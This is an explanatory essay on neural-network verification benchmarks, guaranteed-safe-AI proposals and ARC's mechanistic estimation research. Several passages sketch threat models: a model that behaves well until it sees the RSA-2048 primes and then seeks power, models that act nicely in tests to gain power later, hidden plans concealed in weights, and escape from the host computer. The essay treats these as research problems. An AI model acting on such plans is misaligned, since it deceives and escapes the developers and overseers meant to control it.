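Verifiers can make mistakes for reasons other than rounding, and these mistakes are hard to notice. If a verifier approves a claim and nobody can find a counterexample, the claim may be true or the verifier may have a bug. To tell these apart, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to be wrong on particular secret inputs and right on the inputs around them, which produced 206 counterexamples that strong automated attacks could not find. A verifier that approves a claim disproved by one of these counterexamples has a bug.

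Three of the four verifiers tested approved false claims. In their worst settings, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each approved 10, and the 2023 version of Marabou approved 29. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are separate programs, but they failed on the same networks because both use a library that assumed two settings of an averaging layer were always equal. The library gave wrong bounds when the settings differed, so agreement between the two verifiers was not evidence that either was right.

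The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, although its developers suspect the way it works with an outside optimization program. The 2024 version made none of these errors, but it can't handle some of the networks on which the older version failed.

An annual competition for verifiers has the same difficulty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of SoundnessBench, on which a verifier that claims a proof probably has a bug. In the 2026 competition, verifiers lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one, but the organizers generally didn't know the right answers in advance. If two verifiers disagreed, the one that claimed a counterexample had to produce it.

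Whether a counterexample counts as correct also depends on rounding. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by a tiny amount, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 rules require an input that fits the problem exactly. If the network's output on that input is off by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but its result can't be used to penalize another verifier. The organizers acknowledge that their reference software also rounds, so some borderline cases depend on which software runs the network.

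### From a set of inputs to a deployed model

Even if the theorem, the kernel and the arithmetic are all correct, the guarantee covers only the inputs specified in the theorem. The 95.3% figure for the largest-number transformer, for example, weights all lists equally. If users mostly sent lists for which the proof failed, the guarantee could be as low as 0%. Gross's method allows other weightings, but to choose one, developers would have to know roughly what users will send.

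For a chatbot, the theorem could cover every possible text, nearly all of which would be gibberish. A guarantee of 99.9% accuracy would then be compatible with the model failing on every sentence a person would actually write. The theorem could instead cover only realistic conversations, but its value would then depend on how well someone had described what counts as realistic.

A theorem also applies to only one set of weights. After further training, developers would have to run C again, although the paper argument would still hold because it covers any weights. The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the product, such as the instructions a company adds before a user's message or the software tools the model can use.

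Verified software shows how specific such a guarantee is. The xv6 researchers stress that they proved one precise statement, not that the system has no bugs. They also assume that the Rocq checker and their mathematical model of the processor are correct. During the project they found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the existing processor model that theirs relied on. A theorem proved from a faulty model may not hold for the real computer.

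Researchers can at least state such assumptions exactly. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker, developed and verified with help from AI tools, for use inside the Linux operating system. Its main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms. The link to the C code needs two more, about external functions and fragments of machine code. Anyone who compiles the C code with an unverified compiler must also trust that compiler.

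### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed extending proofs from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may establish only an upper limit on the probability of harm, without ruling harm out.

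The proof can be about something a neural network produces instead of the network's internals. For example, an AI system could design a controller for a power station and supply a proof that the controller keeps the temperature within limits. People could check the proof without examining how the AI system came up with the design. This avoids the need for a compact explanation of a large network, which Gross does not expect anyone to find without retraining the network. But it works only if people can limit the AI system to outputs that a checker can assess.

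Critics object mainly to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong proofs about the physical world are out of reach because nobody has complete models of it or enough data about its current state. The bug in the processor model supports him, because processors are designed to follow written rules and so should be easier to model than the human body or the economy, which aren't. Supporters can answer that a rough model with a stated margin of error is better than none, but the guarantee then depends on the margin being right, which a proof can't establish.

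By late 2026 the verifier had become the easiest of the three parts to build, because AI systems could write proofs longer than any human team would attempt. Most of this work is on ordinary software. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the proposal, co-founded &Truth, a startup that wants AI systems to prove that programs behave as designed. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the startups Axiom and Logical Intelligence have similar aims. People still have to write the specifications, and Metz notes that even verified software may behave unexpectedly, because its designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

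This work is narrower than what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, but it could still help with AI safety. A verified operating system would make it harder for a model to break out of the computer it runs on, and verifying the operating system would require no proof about the model.

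## How far an estimate without a proof can be trusted

ARC's estimators lack even the limited guarantee that a proof gives. Their estimates are right if certain assumptions about the network hold, but an estimate alone doesn't show whether they do.

### Twenty checks among a billion numbers

Winer of the Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a problem about whole numbers. Of the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, what share have an even number of prime factors? The number 10 is 2 × 5 and has two, so it counts. The number 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 and has three, so it doesn't. Give each number i a score λ(i) of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The average score is

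S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)) / 2³⁰

and S is 0 if exactly half the numbers have an even number of prime factors.

Suppose someone factors 20 numbers picked at random and finds that 8 have an even number of prime factors and 12 have an odd number, so the scores add up to −4. Sampling divides −4 by 20 and estimates S at −0.2, which means that 40% of all the numbers have an even number of prime factors. A mechanistic estimator divides −4 by all 2³⁰ numbers and estimates S at about −0.000000004, which means a share of almost exactly 50%.

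This estimator assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that scores of different numbers are "subjectively" uncorrelated. Winer explains the second assumption by imagining a smart gambler with limited time to calculate. Learning the score of one number gives the gambler no reason to change a bet on another, just as the result of an election gives no reason to change a bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is even.

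If both assumptions hold, S would be about 0.00003 away from zero, because a billion fair coin flips, scored +1 and −1, typically add up to around √2³⁰ = 32,768 in one direction or the other. The estimator would be that accurate without factoring any numbers, whereas sampling would need about a billion checks to match it.

If the second assumption is false, the estimator "could have terrible performance", as Winer says. If, for some unknown reason, 60% of the numbers had an odd number of prime factors, a million random checks would find about 600,000 such numbers. Sampling would then estimate the share with an even number of prime factors at 40%, give or take a tenth of a percentage point. The mechanistic estimator would return 49.99% from the same checks.

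A 19th-century mathematician could not have proved either assumption. Mathematicians have since proved the first, and Winer notes that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof that Alpöge announced may have settled the matter. Strictly, the hypothesis implies that over long ranges the scores add up to little more than they would for coin flips, which is all this estimate needs. But ARC doesn't rely on anyone finding a proof. It claims that if the independence assumption is false, some argument describes the missing structure, and that someone could give this argument to the estimator as advice.

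That reply helps only if someone finds the argument. In the imaginary case, people would at least have known from the million checks that something was missing, because 600,000 is much too far from 500,000. They would get no such warning about an event too rare to show up in a sample.

### A guarantee about the average network

ARC's strongest results are Wu and colleagues' theorems about cumulant propagation, which passes summary statistics through a network layer by layer. The algorithm runs on a particular network, but the theorems bound its squared error only on average over networks with random weights.

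Sampling's guarantee is also an average, but over the algorithm's own random draws. For any network, most sets of draws give a good estimate, and anyone who doubts the result can draw again. Cumulant propagation returns the same answer every time, so running it again won't reveal a bad estimate.

An average can hide large errors. Suppose the theorem guarantees a mean squared error of at most ε². An estimator could meet that bound while being exact on 99 networks out of 100 and wrong by 10ε on the last one, or exact on all but one network in a million and wrong by 1,000ε on that one. Such rare errors hardly matter to someone who draws networks at random, but developers use trained networks, and training selects weights that would almost never come up by chance. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only at initialization, before any training.

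ARC's reply is to take the average over something more relevant. Its "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, includes a training algorithm T and an explaining algorithm E. Both receive the same random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. T turns the seed into weights, and E turns it into an explanation, in at most a constant factor more time than training takes. The error condition then averages over seeds as well as over the context c:

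E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

A developer who picks a random seed then gets a network from the population the guarantee covers. The conjecture also applies to every training algorithm, including one designed to produce deceptive models, as long as E can trace what the algorithm does.

This is a much better average, but it is still an average, and so far a conjecture. A company that trains one large model gets only one sample, and the estimate for that model could be wrong even if the average is good. The errors may also fall on the models where they do the most harm. If one seed in a hundred led to a model with a hidden plan, an estimator could be wrong about exactly those models and still satisfy the condition.

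### Why ARC does not check the explanation

The estimator also uses its explanation π without verifying it, and the Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for allowing this. First, the center wants an estimate that is accurate on average over the randomness of training, and a solution to the train-and-explain problem would guarantee that even if π were never verified. The developer runs E, so π doesn't come from an opponent. Second, some true facts about a network have no short proof, such as the fact that training selected it for being unlucky.

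Suppose a network's weights are only 1,000 bits long, and each setting of them gives an unrelated random function from about a million inputs (2²⁰) to 0 or 1. The average output of a typical function is within about 0.05 percentage points of 50%. But the most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions is about 37 standard deviations out, with an average of around 51.8% or 48.2%. If training picked one with 51.8%, the true explanation is that the function is random and happens to be an extreme outlier.

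A cautious estimator that couldn't check the second half of that sentence could use only the first half and would have to start from 50%. Sampling with 75,700 runs would typically give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. The estimator could run the function on the same number of inputs, but that is only 7% of them, and it would still guess 50% for the rest, so its error would be about 1.7 points.

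ARC says that a version with verifiable explanations would have to give the estimator |θ| times as much time, where |θ| is the length of the weights. In the example, that means a thousand times as many runs, which is enough to check every input. For a network with a trillion weights, it means at least a trillion times as much computation, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

ARC is comfortable with an unverified π even in the version of the principle that requires an explanation to exist but no algorithm to produce it. If an all-knowing opponent chose the weights to be as misleading as possible, π may include that fact.

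Both reasons assume that the person using the estimate also controls how the explanation was made, as a developer does when running E alongside its own training. A regulator who receives the finished weights together with an explanation could not tell from the estimator whether the developer had altered π. They would have to watch the training themselves or repeat it, which a proof would make unnecessary.

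### Training a model against its own estimate

ARC plans to train models to lower their estimated probability of catastrophe. Wu and colleagues explain that ordinary training may never include a rare dangerous event, so the model never learns to avoid it. Training on an estimate that includes the event could teach the model to avoid it even if it has never happened.

The difficulty is that an estimate consists of the true probability plus an error, and training can lower the total by changing either one. Take the catastrophe detector with its three one-in-a-million conditions. Suppose training makes each condition half as common but also makes all three hold on the same inputs. An estimator that still assumes independence would return

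(5 × 10⁻⁷)³ ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁹

which is an eighth of the original 10⁻¹⁸. The true probability would now be 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 billion times what it was. Training doesn't have to aim for this. It only has to have no reason to avoid it.

In May 2026 Wu and colleagues reported training a network against a mechanistic estimate, though on a task with no rare events or hidden behavior. They used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". Both networks had four hidden layers, with 16 neurons per layer in the teacher and 8 in the student. The teacher's weights were random. The loss was the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs.

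To estimate this loss without running either network, the researchers treated the two as a single wider network whose halves receive the same input. They used cumulant propagation to track means, variances and covariances through it, and then applied the identity

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

to each output A of the teacher and the matching output B of the student. Gradient descent then adjusted the student to lower the estimate. For comparison, they trained another student in the usual way, with 36 random inputs per step, which takes about as much arithmetic. Each student got 256 steps, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for the two methods.

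Mechanistic distillation worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random once training begins. The second is that the mechanistic estimate has bias but no variance, whereas a loss measured on 36 random inputs has variance but no bias. The sampled loss is too high on some steps and too low on others but right on average. The mechanistic estimate's error is fixed for any given weights, and because the weights change only a little at each step, the error stays similar from one step to the next.

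Random errors partly cancel over many steps. If each of the 256 steps has an error of the same size, random errors add up to about √256 = 16 times that size, while errors in the same direction add up to 256 times that size. Wu and colleagues think this may have favoured ordinary training, and they leave a remedy to future work.

The gap was small, and the networks were much narrower than the ones cumulant propagation was designed for, so the result is weak evidence about whether the method could be made efficient. The bias is more worrying for safety. In this experiment, the researchers could check the estimate by sampling the student's loss. If they were estimating the probability of a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe, they could not check it this way, and training could go on exploiting the error.

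ARC has an outline of an answer. Wu and colleagues propose treating a partly trained network's weights as the sum of a structured component, which training selected, and a random one. The estimator would then need information about the structured component. Winer describes the plan as requiring an estimator that is robust to adversaries, and he thinks this means watching training as it happens, because structure can be hidden in the weights. Neither proposal is yet a testable algorithm.

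### A search for laws that an estimator should obey

Even if nobody can prove an estimator right, it might still have to satisfy some general laws, just as the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 1. An estimator that broke such a law would be untrustworthy for any network. Christiano and colleagues hoped to derive such a law from their principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

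Stated as a rule about the estimator's estimates of its own output, the principle doesn't determine what it should return for any simple problem. So the researchers also stated it for errors across a fixed collection D of problems, such as all tables of numbers drawn at random in a certain way. An estimator G is "accurate" with respect to some quantity X if

E[(Y − G(Y)) × X] = 0

where the average is over problems Y from D. In other words, the errors have no correlation left with X. If they did, adding a multiple of X to the estimate would improve it.

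Suppose every problem has the form Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers that average 0, and the estimator returns 3c₂. Its errors average 0 and are unrelated to its output, so it passes the tests for those two properties. But it ignores c₁, so its errors are correlated with c₁ and it fails the test with X = c₁. The researchers wanted an estimator to pass for a wide range of quantities X at once, and for its own output too.

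They tried this on two problems. The first was to estimate the average product of n correlated normal variables, each with mean 0. The exact answer is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs. With four variables there are three ways, and the average product is

Cov(Z₁,Z₂)Cov(Z₃,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₃)Cov(Z₂,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₄)Cov(Z₂,Z₃)

A sum over all the ways to split 20 variables into pairs has about 655 million terms. One argument might add up some of these terms, and a second might add up a different selection. An estimator that receives both has to combine the two partial sums, and the right combination depends on how many terms appear in both. It should add the sums if they share no terms and average them if they cover the same terms.

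Combining the sums is intractable in general because each argument can cover an enormous number of terms through a shortcut, without listing them, which makes the overlap hard to count. Estimating the overlap by sampling doesn't solve the problem, because the number of samples required can grow exponentially. A slightly different kind of approximation avoids this, but its errors are then related to its output.

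The second problem was the permanent of a table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, it is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column, and nobody knows a fast way to compute it. Three simple estimates use only the row totals, only the column totals, or only the grand total. For a 2 × 2 table they are

- R = (a + b)(c + d)/2
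- C = (a + c)(b + d)/2
- M = (a + b + c + d)²/8

If the collection D consists of tables of independent standard normal numbers, the accurate way to combine R, C and M is 0.8(R + C) − 0.4M. For the table with rows 1, 0 and 0, 0, R and C are both 0 and M is 1/8, so the estimate is −0.05. This can't be right, because a table with no negative numbers can't have a negative permanent.

The researchers could accept a bad first guess, but they wanted a way to correct it once someone noticed that the table had no negative entries. For such tables, R × C/M is a sensible alternative because it is never negative, and it gives the correct answer of 0 here. But it multiplies and divides estimates, whereas accuracy is about adding them, and it doesn't satisfy the accuracy condition for any natural collection of tables. The proposed law therefore required an unreasonable estimator instead of this one.

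For these reasons the researchers rejected accuracy as the formal version of their principle, though they still believe the principle and left open how to state it. ARC's current standard is that a method should do at least as well as sampling. This is easier to apply because anyone can run both methods and compare them, but the comparison works only where sampling gives a usable answer.

### When the estimate is smaller than its error

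For rare events, matching sampling is a weak standard. If an event has a small probability p, the variance of its yes-or-no outcome is about p, so the matching sampling principle allows a typical error of ε√p. With ε = 0.01, which corresponds to 10,000 runs, and p = 10⁻⁶, the allowed error is

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵

or ten times the probability itself. An estimator that returned zero every time would pass, so at this budget the principle promises nothing useful about events this rare.

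Hilton considers rare failures critical for safety because they can become much more common when the inputs change. The model in his 2032 example might have a negligible chance of misbehaving on today's inputs but would almost certainly misbehave in 2032.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives an extreme example, which he credits to Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Nobody can calculate the primes today, but somebody eventually will. A model could behave well until it sees them and then try to take power. Testers could feed it random guesses at the primes, but each guess would have about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being right.

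A perfect estimator would output a probability of about that size. A real one has other errors, and even an error of 10⁻³⁰ elsewhere in the calculation would be vastly larger than that probability. Training the model to lower the estimate would then reduce whatever contributed most to it, and the plan to wait for the primes would remain.

In a reply to Matolcsi, Hilton said that small estimates being "lost in the noise" was among the objections that concerned him most, though Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve it. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that it will need a more sophisticated version of low probability estimation for cases like this, but he knew of no proposal for one.

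## Whether explanations can be found for trained networks

Using ARC's estimators on a deployed model requires finding an explanation π of that model, and nobody can do this yet. Paul Christiano described two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that good explanations exist, which he thinks very likely. The second is that they are not much harder to find than the phenomena they explain, to which he gives less than even odds. For a trained network, the second bet means that finding the explanation should take little more compute than the training run that found the behaviour.

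In August 2026, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals require algorithms that explain trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and that use the explanations to answer questions sampling can't. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of disaster by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He added that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

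### Coincidences that need a reason

Christiano argues from the record of mathematics and physics that explanations exist. For example, simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of a table when they were expected to spread evenly, or a search algorithm that should succeed 1% of the time might succeed 99% of the time. In essentially every such case, he says, people have eventually understood the system well enough to calculate roughly what they had observed. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC hypothesizes that neural networks are much larger than the computations people have explained so far but not different in kind.

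The principle applies only when unlikely things happen much more often than expected. Hilton gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify. There are 1,024 of them, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen, and those ten need no explanation.

Eric Neyman turned the idea into a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, where every output comes from exactly one input. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

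With n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, about 1,024 of their outputs (one in 1,024) will also end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property P is therefore an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something in its structure explains it.

Neyman conjectures that a fast algorithm V can check such explanations. V reads the circuit C and an explanation π and either accepts or rejects. It has to meet two conditions:

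- If C has property P, there is some π, of a length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The condition on random circuits rules out an algorithm that accepts everything. V may still accept some circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance is weaker than a proof. With an extra assumption, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* derives a version in which the 99% can be arbitrarily close to 100%. ARC isn't committed to the conjecture's exact wording and would revise it if someone found a trivial way to satisfy it.

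ARC cares about these circuits because a trained language model is a similar case. Its error on the training data is far lower than that of a network with random weights, so by the same reasoning something must explain it. But even if Neyman's conjecture is true, it would not be enough for ARC's plan. The conjecture is that π exists, and it gives no method for finding it. The length of π, though polynomial, could also be the square of the circuit's size, which would be far too long to use for a network with a trillion weights.

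The Hadamard conjecture in mathematics may also be a counterexample. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for this. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC at the time, says ARC is now more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. He calls this an awkward belief at the foundation of an alignment agenda.

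### Finding the explanation during training

The "train and explain" form of the matching sampling principle nearly formalizes the bet that explanations can be found with little compute, because its algorithm E must produce π in at most a constant factor more time than training takes.

Christiano made an early argument for that bet based on the size of explanations. Suppose that developers found a network by trying random weights until some worked, and that its explanation takes no more bits to write down than the weights. Finding the explanation by trying random ones would then take no longer than finding the network did. Real training improves the weights in small steps, so for the argument to hold there, each small change in the weights should need only a small change in the explanation.

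Christiano acknowledged that an explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. The rules of the Game of Life, which determine whether cells on a grid live or die, fit in about 200 bits, but the explanation for some regularity on the grid might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. Such a pattern can only matter, however, if it often appears by chance, so a search that simulates as many random cells as the grid contains should also find it. He called the general claim plausible because nobody had found a clear counterexample.

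It is less plausible if E sees only the finished weights. Suppose a program accepts 100-bit passwords and misbehaves if the password's SHA-256 hash equals a 256-bit string stored in its code. If the programmer got the string by hashing a password, that password triggers the misbehaviour. If the programmer picked the string at random, almost certainly no password does. Someone who has only the finished program would have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ passwords to find out which happened, whereas someone who watched the programmer choose the string would already know.

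Cryptographers have studied a much more general way to hide structure, called indistinguishability obfuscation. It rewrites a program so that the new code does the same thing but reveals as little as possible about how the original worked. According to Winer of the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe this is possible. If a network's weights could hide structure this way, then in the worst case no practical analysis of the finished network would recover it.

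This is why ARC plans to watch training. Winer gives the example of a model that learns that a chemical would work well in refrigerators but would destroy the ozone layer. The training step that taught the model this fact would also add it to π, so an estimate of the risk of catastrophe could take it into account even if no person knew it. He thinks nobody could extract all such facts from a finished model, but that collecting them during training is probably possible.

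There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would hide structure as thoroughly as a cryptographer would, so ordinary networks may be easier to explain than this worst case. But ARC wants methods that would work even on a model trying to deceive its developers.

If E has to watch training, ARC can't explain an already trained model. Matolcsi points out that a company might only be adapting a base model from years earlier, so ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch. E would also have to start during pretraining, when a language model is only learning to predict the next piece of text. The explanation at that stage would have to be general enough that developers could later adapt it to explain any specific behaviour, such as the model not causing catastrophes. Matolcsi thinks this is possible in theory but very daunting.

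### Trained weights in a wide network

Training does not always make a network harder to analyze. Suppose a network has random weights w in its first layer and trained weights a in its second, and computes

y = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ·x)

If the inputs are standard normal, the average of y is exactly

(a₁|w₁| + … + aₙ|wₙ|)/√(2π)

where |wᵢ| is the length of the list of weights into neuron i. Calculating this takes about as much arithmetic as running the network once, whatever values training gave to a.

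The difficulty begins when the network applies another ReLU to y, because cumulant propagation then relies on y being nearly Gaussian. In the earlier example with pairs of inputs, the error was about 360 times as large when y depended on one pair as when it added up 128 pairs. Training can cause the same increase in error in a wide network by putting all of a neuron's weight on two inputs.

An explanation could fix this by naming the two inputs, which would let the estimator calculate that neuron's average exactly. In a real network, training changes many neurons at once in ways that depend on each other, and ARC has no general method for turning those changes into advice.

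### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of activations called the hidden state. The update is

new h = ReLU(Wh + ux)

where h is the hidden state, x is the next number, and W and u are weights. After the last number, another table of weights turns the hidden state into a score for each position.

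The smallest of the three networks ARC describes has 10 weights. It takes a list of two numbers and has to give the position of the smaller one. ARC worked out by hand how it does this and wrote down an ideal version with two neurons. After this version reads x₁ and x₂, one neuron holds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the other holds ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network outputs "first position".

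The trained network is slightly off. In the cases that matter, it compares the two numbers after multiplying them by factors that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are nearly equal. The predicted error rate is

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get this close.

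Under surprise accounting, the explanation totals about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing factors in four regions of the input space, and 22 for their near-equality in two others. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about that much selection, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

This method checks each region where the network is linear, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but were less sure that they fully understood the network.

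They could not do this for a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found that a few of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 contains roughly the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 contains the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. After the network reads 4 and then 9, for example, neuron 2 contains about 4 and neuron 4 contains about 5. Other neurons contain the largest number when one position is ignored, minus the latest number.

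This gave the researchers enough insight to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time, but not enough to explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade version, and they had not accounted for the errors in their approximations.

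Testing this network on ten thousand random lists would measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, using roughly 29 million multiplications. ARC's open challenge is to estimate the accuracy equally well by reasoning from the weights, with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo models a major breakthrough. Because an estimate for one network could be close by luck, ARC suggests testing a method on many noisy copies of the network, or on networks trained from other random seeds. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described this target as "surprisingly difficult to achieve".

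A reader of *Returning to ARC* claims to have solved the problem with a tool that calculates the accuracy of the 432-weight network exactly. The code is private, so outsiders can't check the claim. The reported result matches a sampled estimate to six decimal places. Sampling would normally need about 180 billion runs to be that precise, so the tool may have sorted the same sampled inputs into categories instead of deducing the accuracy from the weights.

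Analyzing a network by hand, even correctly, would not meet ARC's needs, because nobody could repeat the analysis for a network with a trillion weights. ARC regards the work on the smaller networks as preparation for developing an algorithm that would do the same job. Winer says that good toy examples of structured problems would be "a huge win", and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

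### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd ran a public contest on random networks, the step before trained ones. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average activation of each final neuron over Gaussian inputs, with as little squared error as possible. Hilton and colleagues explain that ARC hopes to find good estimators for random networks and then work out how to adapt them after each step of training.

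| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Arithmetic operations allowed per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Time allowed per network | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Both budgets would pay for about 65,000 runs of the network, if each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation.

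In the first phase, skye_nygaard's entry (*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, 2026) used a fixed set of inputs that doesn't depend on the network. The inputs lie on a sphere, and any polynomial of degree up to five has the same average over them as over the whole sphere. The entry scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes an entry that used ARC's preferred approach and scored about six times worse than skye_nygaard's. Both figures come from the contestants.

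Variations of sampling tended to do best in the first phase, so AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower for the second to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. This makes sense if the aim is to improve those methods, but a good result in the second phase would not show that they beat sampling on networks in general. At least one contestant in the second phase built on the version of cumulant propagation that tracks cumulants up to the third order. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due on 15 November.

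The second phase also had stricter rules on computation. Entries had to do all their arithmetic through a library that counts operations, and could not use compiled code or parallel threads, because computation the library doesn't count would make the comparison meaningless.

ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to see whether they can make progress on its research when the goal is to improve a numerical score. According to the cumulant entry's write-up, Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents under a person's direction. Christiano's plans for ARC also rely on this kind of help, and he was hiring someone to automate as much of the research as possible.

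At the end of September 2026, the newest post on ARC's blog was still Winer's overview. In August, Christiano described ARC as believing that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than estimates from the best empirical method. The counterexample that Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in December seems to be evidence against that belief, but not against the matching sampling principle.

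### Facts that only data can supply

A short formula describes the inputs to the networks in AlgZoo and the contest, but language models learn from text written by people. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he doubted its agenda would work. In 2025 he wrote that his biggest fear was about empirical regularities, which are facts about the data that have to be learned from examples.

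GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American politics, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept this as a brute fact. But if explanations may accept brute facts, one could also accept that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. That explanation would not reveal whether the model behaves nicely in tests only to gain power later. Matolcsi knew of no good way to decide which brute facts an explanation may accept.

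He also worried about how an algorithm would decide what to spend its effort on. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for finding deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory before reaching anything related to deception, but one that ignored deeper explanations might miss the deception too.

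Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. In 2025 it had considered treating some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as the rule of thumb in chess that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now holds that it must explain purely computational behaviour in full. The rules of chess, the network's weights and its opponent's program together determine how often the network wins, so ARC should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers that rate, and do so more accurately than by playing out games. It may learn only facts about an unknown source of data from examples, so it can no longer attribute a failure to explain a chess network to a brute fact.

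Christiano uses simplicity to distinguish "Obama follows Barack" from "the model behaves nicely". The first fact takes very few parameters to state. The second is about the model itself, so it is roughly as complicated as the whole model, and a learning algorithm that prefers simple facts would not adopt it. The algorithm would instead learn many small facts about the world and derive the model's behaviour from those facts and the weights. This answer to the objection depends on the same two bets, that such a derivation exists and that an algorithm can find it.

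Christiano grants that someone still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. He proposes learning roughly the ones the model learned, since predicting the model's performance should require them. Matolcsi had also asked how to explain a model that uses outside tools, such as a program that runs code. Christiano would treat a tool's reliability as another fact to learn from data. He thinks ARC could test these ideas quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't do yet.

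Winer justifies the division by saying that training has optimized the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas the data has not been optimized this way unless someone has tampered with it. He describes a simple case that combines learning from data with calculating from the model. Suppose the inputs to a function come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we have T examples. We could average the function's outputs on the examples, or we could use the examples to estimate the mean and then calculate the function's average from that estimate. If the function is ReLU and the true mean is 0, the squared error is about 0.34/T for the first method and 0.25/T for the second.

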